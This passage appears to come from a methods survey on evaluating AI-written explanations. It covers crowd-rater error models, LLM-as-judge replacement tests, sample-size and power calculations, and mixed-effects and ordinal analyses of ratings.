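All these rules give every rater the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) proposed a method that weights raters by how often they seem to be wrong, even when nobody knows the right answers.

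The method starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. From this guess it estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is right. It then works out the right answers again, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. If π_j(t, r) is the probability that rater j answers r when the right answer is t, and p(t) is how common t is, then

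P(t | r_1, …, r_m) ∝ p(t) × π_1(t, r_1) × … × π_m(t, r_m).

For example, one rater may be wrong 5% of the time and two others each wrong 40% of the time, with good and bad explanations equally common. If the first rater calls an explanation bad and the other two call it good, the odds that it is good are (0.60/0.40)² × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.12, a probability of about 11%. A majority vote would have accepted it. A rater who calls every explanation good has no influence, because that answer is equally likely whether the explanation is good or bad.

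These estimates need a fair number of ratings from each person, so a crowdworker who leaves after five explanations provides too few. The method also assumes that every explanation has one correct rating and that raters' errors are independent. Someone with an unusual but defensible standard will therefore appear to make many errors. If most raters mistake tidy chains of thought for faithful ones, the method will assign the highest error rate to the one person who rates them correctly.

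### A crowdsourced study of neuron descriptions

A simpler approach is to measure one error rate for all raters and use it to interpret their votes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for neurons in two image models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Their earlier paper had shown that raters who see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can't tell when a description is too broad. In the new study, they wanted to know how well a description fits the neuron's behaviour on all inputs.

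Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the name of a concept, such as "ground beetle", with 15 photographs, and selected the ones that contained it. The researchers then compared these selections with the neuron's activations, so workers never had to judge the neuron, whose workings they couldn't see.

The comparison uses the correlation coefficient,

ρ = (1/N) × Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c),

where a_i is the neuron's activation on photograph i, c_i is 1 if the photograph contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over all N photographs. The correlation is high if the neuron is active on photographs of beetles and inactive on the rest. A description that is too broad lowers it, and so does one that is too narrow.

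Measuring this exactly would be expensive. Rating one photograph once cost $0.004, so rating all 50,000 photographs in the collection three times would cost $600 for a single description. A small random sample doesn't work, because most concepts are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a lizard, 90 random photographs have a 91% chance of including no lizard.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose photographs that were likely to be informative. They used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image, to guess which photographs contained the concept. A photograph was more likely to enter the sample if its activation and its SigLIP score were both far from average. This method is called importance sampling, and it requires a correction. If a photograph was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw, it gets a tenth of the weight. The researchers report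 that this method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the ratings, both in simulations and with real workers. Choosing photographs by activation alone worked less well, but still much better than random sampling.

### Why rare concepts need more ratings

The researchers measured the workers' error rate using five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". Nine people labelled each of 300 inputs, and their answers differed from the collection's own labels 13% of the time.

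An error rate of 13% causes serious trouble with rare concepts. Suppose 100 photographs out of 10,000 show a lizard, and two people independently label every photograph. They both say yes to about 76 of the 100 lizards (0.87² = 0.757). They also both say yes by mistake to about 167 of the other 9,900 photographs (0.13² = 0.0169). Of the 243 photographs with two yes votes, only 76, or 31%, contain a lizard.

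Bayes' rule gives the same result directly. If β is the prior, the probability that a photograph contains the concept before anyone has rated it, and η is the error rate, then after k yes votes and no others the probability is

P = β(1 − η)^k / (β(1 − η)^k + (1 − β)η^k).

| Yes votes, with no dissent | Prior of 1% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
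| 4 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |

Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same amount. When the concept is in half the photographs, two yes votes make it about 98% likely to be present. When it is in one photograph out of 100, the odds start at 1 to 99, and even three yes votes leave a one-in-four chance that the raters are wrong. A no cancels a yes, so at that rate a photograph that wins a majority by two votes to one has only a 6% chance of containing the concept.

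The same calculation applies to rare faults in explanations. If only 1% of chains of thought contradict themselves, most of the chains that two error-prone raters flag will contain no contradiction.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that both kinds of error are equally common. The second assumption may not be true, since a worker in a hurry is probably more likely to overlook a small lizard than to select a photograph without one. The five concepts were also deliberately easy, so the error rate for an obscure species of beetle could be well above 13%. The researchers note that this may favour simple descriptions over those that require specialist knowledge.

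### From $108,000 to $720

Oikarinen and colleagues compared averaging and majority voting with Bayes' rule. They tried Bayes' rule with two priors. One was 1% for every photograph, and the other was SigLIP's estimate for each photograph, kept between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Bayes' rule with the uniform prior did about as well as a majority vote. With two raters, the methods are almost the same. A majority vote requires both raters to say yes, while Bayes' rule gives 0.0002, 0.01 and 0.31 for zero, one and two yes votes. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers, so these values work much like 0, 0 and 1. Only the SigLIP prior brought a large improvement, reaching the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings.

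In the main study, two people rated 90 photographs for each description, which cost 90 × 2 × $0.004 = $0.72. Five methods had each described 100 neurons in each of the two models, so rating all 1,000 descriptions cost $720. The researchers estimated that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000, or 150 times as much, by multiplying the thirtyfold saving from sampling by the fivefold saving from the SigLIP prior. Relying on human ratings alone means giving up the fivefold saving. On the five test neurons, the chosen design's expected error was about 12% of the true correlation when it used the SigLIP prior and 16% when it used the uniform prior.

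The best descriptions came from Linear Explanations, a method that searches for the concept whose presence best predicts the neuron's activation over its whole range. The table shows each method's average correlation.

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
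| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

### SigLIP's part in the result

The winning version of Linear Explanations learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels. The researchers also used SigLIP to help choose the photographs, to supply one of the priors, and to compute the automatic scores by which they chose methods for the study. The winner might therefore have done well partly because the evaluation used the same model.

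The SigLIP prior is the most worrying of these connections, because it can override the raters. If the prior probability that a photograph contains the concept is at its upper limit and both people say it doesn't, Bayes' rule still gives a probability of 0.96 that it does. If the prior is at its lower limit, two yes votes raise the probability only to 0.04. At a 13% error rate, four people must agree to override a prior at either limit. The prior also raised the winning method's score on ViT-B-16 by 0.087, more than it raised any other method's.

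The uniform prior doesn't use SigLIP, and Linear Explanations still leads on both models with it. This is good evidence that the SigLIP prior alone didn't produce the result. But this lead is much less certain than the "sizeable" one described in the paper's conclusion. On ResNet-50, the lead over the next method is 0.021, and the two averages have standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013. On ViT-B-16, it is 0.028, with standard errors of 0.018 and 0.016.

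The uniform prior also leaves the sampling unchanged. The weights correct for the sampling on average over many samples, but a single sample of 90 photographs will usually miss lizards that SigLIP fails to recognise. If the neuron also does not respond to those lizards, the description "lizard" will look better than it is. Repeating part of the study with photographs chosen by activation alone would show how much this matters.

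Another problem is that the study left out a second version of Linear Explanations, which learns from the collection's own labels instead of SigLIP's. This version had better automatic scores than two of the included methods on ResNet-50 and four on ViT-B-16. Including it would have helped show whether the winner's success came from the method or from SigLIP.

### Two people and a language model

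SigLIP in effect served as an extra rater, and a large language model can do the same for written explanations. ACORN was an early test of this, using 2024 models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each of the 3,500 explanations, Brassard and colleagues took the majority vote of all five human raters as the reference, then checked how closely smaller groups of raters matched it, with and without a model added.

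| Human raters | What adding a model did to the correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| 4 | rose by 0.004, from 0.91 |
| 3 | fell slightly, from 0.89 |
| 2 | rose by 0.019, to 0.83 |
| 1 | rose by 0.016 |

Two people and a model reached 0.83, while three people reached 0.89, so adding a third person seemed more useful than adding a model. Brassard and colleagues advise against replacing human raters completely. They suggest using models during development and for filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

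But the reference includes the raters' own votes, which favours the groups made up only of people. If all five raters tossed a coin for every yes/no question, the majority vote of any three would still have a correlation of 0.625 with the majority vote of all five. Replacing one of the three with an outside coin would lower the correlation to 0.375. Real raters agree much more than coins do, so the advantage in ACORN must be smaller, but it could account for some or all of the gap between 0.83 and 0.89. A fair comparison would need a reference from people in neither group.

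### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with each human rater in turn. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining raters, so the reference never includes the ratings being compared. It needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items.

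Suppose Ana, Ben and the model accept an explanation and Cara rejects it. When the test leaves out Cara, the model wins because it agrees with both of the other raters and Cara agrees with neither. When the test leaves out Ana, she and the model each agree with one of the other two raters, and the tie counts as a win for both.

For each person, ρ_f is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if the data show convincingly that

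ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the model would replace a crowdworker and 0.2 when it would replace an expert. The model passes if it beats at least half the people, after a correction for comparing it with several of them.

The size of the allowance, ε, can change the result. Suppose the model does better than Cara on 20 of 100 explanations, worse on 25 and equally well on 55. Then ρ_f is 0.75 and ρ_h is 0.80. With ε at 0.2 the model beats her, but with ε at 0.1 the evidence is too weak to conclude that it does.

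Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, none of which contains ratings of model explanations. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied even within a dataset. For summaries of news articles, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency with the article. A study that asks several questions about each explanation should therefore test the model on each question separately.

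The test works poorly on typical crowdsourced data, where hundreds of people each rate a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require knowing who gave which rating. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this with resampled items to estimate the uncertainty in the difference. The model passes if there is strong evidence that alpha fell by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.40, for example, the allowed drop is 0.06.

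The 18 models passed this test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, but no model passed on a dataset about persuasion. One collection of photographs also had independent correct labels, which made it possible to check the test's verdicts. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

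Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when agreement is very low. Several published explanation ratings fall below this limit, including those from Huang and colleagues' crowdworkers. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could make a model look good by comparing it with weak raters.

A pass is also little evidence that a model agrees with minorities among the raters. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole group of raters, but only one also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Both tests reward agreement with the people in the study, and Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes/no answers the best possible judge in their test always predicts the majority vote. A model that accepts every tidy chain of thought as faithful will therefore pass if the people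 in the study do the same.

### Newer models as judges of explanations

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that most research on LLM judges has dealt with text other than explanations, such as summaries and educational feedback. The strongest recent result on explanations comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of why a request was denied, in a task where the right answer was known. The judges saw the case, what the person wanted and one explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed.

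The researchers scored each judge by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct explanation above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. The researchers also ranked 20 models by the average rating of their explanations, and the rankings from GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B almost matched the ranking by true outcomes.

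The wording of the task affected even the best judge, GPT-6 Luna. Its ratings of overall quality separated good advice from bad with an AUROC of 0.94 when the researchers asked for them straight after the more specific question about the outcome, but 0.89 when they asked for them separately.

Results are less clear for qualities without a known answer. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three LLM judges and 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The LLM judges were a reasonable substitute for people in assessing whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair. On brevity, however, they passed about 90% of the explanations, while people passed 58%. These figures are rough with so small a sample, but a difference that large would badly distort a reported pass rate.

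The judges in that study also agreed with one another more than people did. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for explanations of recommendations. It would be a mistake to conclude that three models are worth more than three people. If the errors of k raters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

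k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent raters. With three judges and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.15, so the second and third judges add almost nothing. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it above 1.25.

### Errors shared with the model under test

The danger is greater when the judge makes the same errors as the model that wrote the explanations, because it is then unlikely to mark them down. Models that learned from similar text can repeat the same false claims, and models from one developer may also have had similar training.

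Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, 20 of which contain a false claim. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the model's catches 80% of the false claims and marks 84 explanations as correct. A second judge, from the same family as the model, makes the same mistake as the model on 15 of the 20 claims and accepts them. It catches four of the other five, so it marks 96 explanations as correct. Now suppose another model also makes 20 false claims in 100 explanations, but the second judge shares none of its mistakes. The judge catches 16 of them and marks 84 explanations as correct. The first model then appears to be 12 points better, although both make the same number of errors.

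*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* reports a partial check in which leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. This is reassuring, but a judge's own explanations were only about 140 of the 2,800 it rated, so even a moderate weakness on them would hardly affect the total. The check also leaves in explanations by closely related models. In addition, the judges could compare each explanation with the case in front of them instead of relying on prior knowledge. Shared errors are more likely when an explanation depends on outside facts, such as how a drug acts.

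People and models can also share errors, which comparing their ratings won't reveal. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, longer explanations got higher ratings from both people and models (the rank correlations between length and rating were 0.46 and 0.51). Longer explanations may be better, or people and models may both be mistaking length for quality. To find out, a researcher could add sentences that provide no information and see whether the ratings rise.

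A judge from a different developer reduces the risk of shared errors but doesn't remove it. People can also help by checking a random sample of the explanations the judge passed against a reliable source. Checking only the explanations it rejected, or those on which several judges disagreed, would miss the errors the judges share.

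## How many explanations and raters does a study need?

A researcher who has people check a random sample of explanations has to decide how large the sample should be. Suppose raters accept 50 of 100 explanations by one system. If the explanations are independent, meaning that each belongs to a different, randomly chosen input and gets one judgement from a different person, the standard error of the acceptance rate p is

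SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

where n is the number of explanations. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times the sample. A margin of 5 points needs 384 explanations, and a margin of 3 points needs 1,067. Five explanations of the same input don't count as five independent ones, since a difficult input may spoil them all.

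### Comparing two systems

Comparing two systems takes more explanations than describing one, because both acceptance rates are uncertain. Suppose people would accept 60% of system A's explanations and 50% of system B's if they rated every explanation the systems could write. With 100 independent explanations from each system, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points. The observed difference must be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only about 30% of such studies would find one that large. This 30% is the study's statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

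Low power also distorts the significant results. In this example, every significant result in A's favour overstates the true difference of 10 points by at least about 4 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example in which people choose between two systems. If 65% of all people prefer system B, a sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time. A sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time, and its significant results will exaggerate the preference more.

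Researchers usually aim for 80% power. With independent samples, the number of explanations needed from each system is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 50% this gives 384. The usual test for two proportions needs a few more, so the study should have about 390 explanations from each system. Telling 55% from 50% would take about 1,560 from each.

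A small study that finds no significant difference between two systems hasn't shown that they are equally good. If raters accept 50 of 100 explanations from each system, the true difference could be as large as 14 percentage points in either direction.

### Rating both systems on the same inputs

If both systems explain the same inputs, neither can come out ahead just by getting the easier ones.

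The standard test for such paired yes/no data is McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs on which the two verdicts differ. If raters accept only A's explanation for n_A inputs and only B's for n_B inputs, the test statistic is

χ² = (n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The number of inputs needed for 80% power is about

n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d²,

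where d is the difference in acceptance rates and s is the share of inputs with different verdicts. For a difference of 10 points:

| Inputs with different verdicts | Only A accepted | Only B accepted | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 390 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 233 |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 155 |

In the top row, the verdicts on the two systems are unrelated, so pairing saves nothing. In the middle row, the study needs 466 judgements instead of 780. Noisy ratings reduce the saving, because careless raters give different verdicts on two equally good explanations. A small pilot study can provide an estimate of s.

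### Dividing a fixed number of ratings

A researcher who can afford 300 ratings could collect one for each of 300 explanations or three for each of 100. If N explanations get K ratings each, and all the rating errors are independent, the variance of the system's average is

Var = σ_f²/N + σ_a²/(NK).

As in the news summary study by Chaganty and colleagues, σ_f² is the variance between the explanations' true average ratings and σ_a² is the variance between ratings of the same explanation. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.7. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.3, about the same as the pooled alpha for SNLI in the GPT-3 study.

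| Explanations | Ratings of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.073 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.111 |

Every row has the same total number of ratings, so rating noise adds 0.7/300 to the variance in each. The rows differ only in how well the explanations represent the system's work, and 300 explanations represent it better than 30. With three ratings per explanation, a study would need 160 explanations, and therefore 480 ratings, to match the precision of the first row.

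This comparison assumes that extra explanations cost nothing. If preparing a new instance costs c times as much as one rating, the most efficient number of ratings per explanation is

K = √(c × σ_a²/σ_f²).

With the variances above, three ratings per instance are best when an instance costs about four times as much as a rating. An instance could cost that much if the researcher has to run experiments on the model to find what caused each answer. For ordinary free-text explanations, which a model can write by the thousand, c is close to zero and the formula gives a single rating per instance.

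Automatic scores can save some ratings too. Chaganty and colleagues subtracted from each human rating the part that an automatic score predicted, using a score they had standardised over a much larger set of outputs. The result still estimates what people would say, even if the automatic score is biased. The number of ratings falls by a factor of

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where γ is σ_a²/σ_f² and ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the true average human rating. With the scores available in 2018, they saved only 7% to 13% of the cost. If γ is 1, an LLM judge with a correlation of 0.7 would save about a quarter of the ratings, and even a perfect judge would save only half.

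### When one explanation needs several ratings

Collecting a single rating per explanation is efficient for estimating a system's average, but one rating is weak evidence about any particular explanation. Ratings of other sentences don't help a researcher decide whether GPT-3's sentence about cooking is good enough to publish.

*SHOE* (2026) shows how imprecise one item's score can be. Five people rated the similarity of each of 500 pairs of human-object interactions from 0 to 4, and ratings of the same pair had a standard deviation of about 0.76. The standard error of a five-rater average is therefore 0.76/√5 = 0.34. The researchers consider this precise enough to tell items apart, but two pairs' averages would have to differ by nearly one point for the difference to be statistically significant. Halving the standard error would take 20 raters per pair.

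A pilot study can help set the number. For *PainterBench* (2026), which has people rate the creativity and recognisability of drawings by language models, the researchers planned a pilot with 30 drawings to estimate r, the reliability of a single rating. They wanted an average with a reliability of at least 0.75, which by the Spearman-Brown formula requires

k = 3(1 − r)/r

ratings, rounded up. Since 30 drawings give only a rough estimate of r, they used the lower bound for each question. This led to 12 ratings for creativity and 8 for recognisability, and they chose 12 for both. If r is 0.40, like the alpha for acceptability on CommonsenseQA in the GPT-3 study, the rule gives five ratings.

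Studies of disagreement also need more than one rating per explanation, because a single rating can't show whether people are divided. Repeated ratings are also needed when faults are rare, because a single report of a fault is then often a mistake. The neuron study with 90 photographs per description used two raters for each.

### The trade-off between items and raters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations in *Forest vs Tree* to study how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human labels, on topics such as toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations and tweets about jobs. From this model they generated "gold" human answers and the answers of two artificial systems. System A drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and system B did the same with some noise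 mixed in, so A was always better. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations distinguished A from B.

The best combination depended on the measure used to compare the systems with people. Accuracy measures whether a system's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full distributions of answers, so it distinguishes a 60 to 40 split from a 90 to 10 split. The table gives the smallest total that reached p ≤ 0.05 when B contained 30% noise, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that total.

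| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Per item | Total variation: total ratings | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Accuracy usually needed only one or two ratings per item, while total variation needed many, because errors in an average can cancel out but distances can't, since they are never negative. If half of all people would accept an explanation, a single rating of 0 or 1 is always 0.5 away from the true share, and averaging this distance over thousands of such explanations won't reduce it.

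Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present the work as evidence that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and say that reliable results often need more than ten. This advice fits studies that try to reproduce the range of human opinion, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an average rating or an acceptance rate.

The high numbers of ratings per item are partly a result of how the simulation was designed. A total of 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 per tweet cover only one tweet. So few items were enough because B had the same proportion of noise on every item. A real system may explain cooking well and medicine badly, and eight instances could easily miss this. Pandita and colleagues note that they haven't checked their results with newly collected data. Confidence intervals also gave a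 different answer from p-values, since the intervals for total variation were narrowest with ten or fewer ratings per item.

The same four researchers found a similar split with numerical ratings in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). Extra raters helped most when the researchers measured the average distance between a system's scores and people's, while extra items helped most when they counted how often one system came closer to people's scores than the other. With 1,000 items, the distance measure needed at least 25 raters per item. The researchers suggest adapting the method to ratings of generated text by dropping the gold answers and simulating only the ratings each system receives. That version would suit explanations better.

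### Strict and lenient raters

The variance formula assumed that all rating errors are independent, but a strict rater is strict about every explanation. Suppose 0.1 of the 0.7 in rating noise comes from stable differences in severity. If R people each give the same number of ratings, the variance of the average becomes

Var = σ_f²/N + σ_s²/R + σ_e²/(NK),

where σ_s² is the variance in severity (0.1) and σ_e² is the remaining noise (0.6). With three raters, the severity term alone gives a standard error of √(0.1/3) = 0.18. A system's average could be that far off just because of who took part, even if they rated a million explanations.

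The table shows the total standard error for three ratings of each of 100 explanations.

| Raters | Explanations per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.196 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.091 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.073 |

Spreading the ratings over more people costs little extra if they need no training. But selecting and training 300 people would be expensive, so studies with demanding questions often rely on a small group.

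If the same people rate both systems, a rater's severity largely cancels out. Someone who always gives half a point less than average does so for both systems, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. With 100 explanations from each system, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 if three people rate system A and three others rate system B, but 0.10 if the same three people rate both.

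The cancellation isn't perfect. A strict rater who gives A's explanations the lowest grade can't grade B's any lower. Some raters also prefer A's style and others prefer B's, and these preferences remain in the difference.

To keep raters from comparing two explanations of the same input, the researcher can split the inputs in half. One group of raters sees system A's explanations for the first half and system B's for the second, and another group sees the reverse, so everyone still rates both systems.

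### How well powered are typical studies?

Card and colleagues surveyed papers with human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. They examined 117 comparisons between a new model and the best competing one, taken from 41 papers. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. The most common number of ratings per item was three, used in 57% of experiments. However, 34% didn't report the number of ratings per item, and 28% didn't report how many people took part.

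The researchers estimated the power of such studies by simulating experiments in which every worker rated every item. They based the variation between workers and between items on several large sets of ratings of machine-written text. With the more typical, high-variance settings, three workers and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly a full step on a five-point scale. With low variance, detecting a difference of 0.05 required at least ten workers per item.

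The published settings show where the problem lies. In the high-variance case, workers' preferences between systems have a standard deviation of 0.11, items' effects on the difference 0.14, and the leftover noise 0.26. For three workers and 100 items, the variance of the difference is therefore about

0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300 = 0.0040 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 = 0.0047.

About 86% of the variance in the estimated difference comes from the preferences of the three raters, so adding items would hardly reduce it. If 30 people rated ten of the items each, the total number of ratings would stay the same, but the detectable difference would fall from 0.19 to about 0.09. Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item, but in this calculation the total number of workers seems to matter more.

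None of these ratings were of explanations, so ratings of explanations may vary by a different amount. Studies of explanations usually have similar designs, though. The GPT-3 study also collected three ratings per explanation, although it used 250 instances per dataset.

### Why ordinary tests give false alarms

Common tests such as the t-test treat every rating as independent, but ratings by the same person all reflect how harshly that person rates, and ratings of the same instance all reflect how difficult that instance is. 300 ratings by three people therefore contain less information than 300 by 300 people.

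Suppose two systems are equally good, and three people each rate 100 explanations by A while three others each rate 100 by B. With the variances from the severity example, a test that ignores the grouping of ratings by rater and treats all 600 as independent gives a standard error of 0.08, but the true value is 0.28. More than half of such studies would report a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports simulations in which standard tests that ignored such grouping raised the false-positive rate up to eightfold.

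The same mistake makes planned studies too small. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeated part of their earlier work while tracking who gave each rating. In the collection of toxic comments, the same people had rated each batch of 20. When the researchers ignored this, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect B's lower accuracy, but the number rose to 2,500 once they accounted for it.

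### What a mixed-effects model does

A mixed-effects model separates the sources of variation that a simple test lumps together. Card and colleagues use the form

y = β₀ + W₀ + I₀ + (β₁ + W₁ + I₁)x + e,

where y is one rating and x shows which system wrote the explanation.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | the baseline rating |
| β₁ | the average difference between the systems |
| W₀ | how lenient this rater is |
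| I₀ | how easy this instance is to explain |
| W₁ | how much this rater favours one system |
| I₁ | how much this instance favours one system |
| e | everything else |

The study estimates β₁, the average difference between the two systems. The model treats the raters and instances as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. If raters differ a lot in which system they prefer, the uncertainty about β₁ grows, because another group of raters might have preferred the other system.

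A statistical model can't make up for a poor sample, however. Three people aren't enough to estimate how much raters in general vary, and the software may fail to produce an estimate or may return zero. The model also needs an identifier for each rater, so nobody else can run this analysis if researchers publish only the average rating of each explanation.

### What an ordinal model does

The mixed-effects model above treats grades as numbers with equal steps. An ordinal model assumes instead that each rater has a continuous impression of quality and that the grades divide this impression into ranges, which need not be equally wide. In an ordered probit model, the probability of grade i is

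P(Y = i) = Φ(τ_i − η) − Φ(τ_{i−1} − η),

where η is the explanation's quality, τ_i is the boundary between grades i and i + 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lowest grade has no lower boundary and the highest has no upper one.

Suppose the four boundaries of a five-point scale are at −1.5, −0.5, 0 and 1. The table shows how the same improvement in quality affects the average grade at two places on the scale.

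| Quality before and after | Average grade before | Average grade after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.5 | 3.28 | 3.82 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 → 2 | 4.60 | 4.81 | 0.21 |

Near the top of the scale, most explanations already get a 5, the highest grade, so the average shows less than half of the improvement. The ordinal model can estimate the rest from the share of explanations that get each grade. It can also include the same effects for raters and instances.

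Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested how much statistical power a study loses by assuming that the steps on a rating scale are equal. They fitted ordinal models to six sets of ratings of computer-written text, then used those models to simulate new studies with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per item. Each simulated participant rated only 25 items, which is more realistic than Card and colleagues' design. They ran 100 simulations for each combination and analysed the data with a linear and an ordinal mixed-effects model.

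The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting, especially when the difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. In the real data, 9 of 12 estimated differences were smaller than three quarters of the distance between neighbouring boundaries. A study with 100 items and three ratings each needed the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless variance was low.

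These results probably show the ordinal model at its best, because Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from an ordinal model. Real raters may not divide the scale at the same fixed boundaries. The saving also won't be 50% in every study, but an ordinal analysis needs no extra ratings, so it's a sensible default for grades. Converting the grades to yes or no before the analysis would discard information.

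### When a plain mean is enough

A plain mean of the ratings is often a good summary, and when there is a problem, it is usually with the standard error. The simple formula for the standard error is correct if each person rates one explanation and each explanation belongs to a different input.

In a balanced study where every rater scores both systems, a researcher can subtract each rater's average score for system B from their average for system A, then run an ordinary t-test on these differences. With 40 raters, the test has 40 values, however many explanations each rater scored. This accounts for differences between raters, and largely accounts for differences between instances if the raters saw different ones. If they all saw the same few instances, the researcher should also check that the result holds when comparing averages per instance.

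Treating grades as numbers is easiest to defend when the grades are spread over the middle of the scale and the two systems have similarly shaped distributions. It also makes sense when the decision depends on the average itself, for example if a website displays average stars. Howcroft and Rieser accept that a simple test on the share of positive answers may be enough when the difference is large. They warn that a researcher who counts on a large difference and is wrong will have paid for ratings without being able to answer the question.

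### What to fix before collecting data

Decisions made after seeing the ratings can produce a significant result from noise. A researcher who tests the data after each fifth of the planned ratings, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. Testing seven unrelated qualities and reporting whichever is significant raises the chance to 30%. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering their plan, as Levy and colleagues did with their test of chains of thought. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites figures showing that only 13% of papers on text generation explicitly stated their hypotheses, and 23% reported a statistical analysis of their human evaluation.

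The sample size should be based on the smallest difference that would matter, not the difference the researcher hopes to find or the one found in a small pilot, which could be far too high. If a company would switch systems only for a gain of at least 10 points, the study doesn't need to detect a gain of 3.

Formulas can give a first estimate of the sample size, but they don't cover designs with several sources of variation. Card and colleagues recommend simulation instead:

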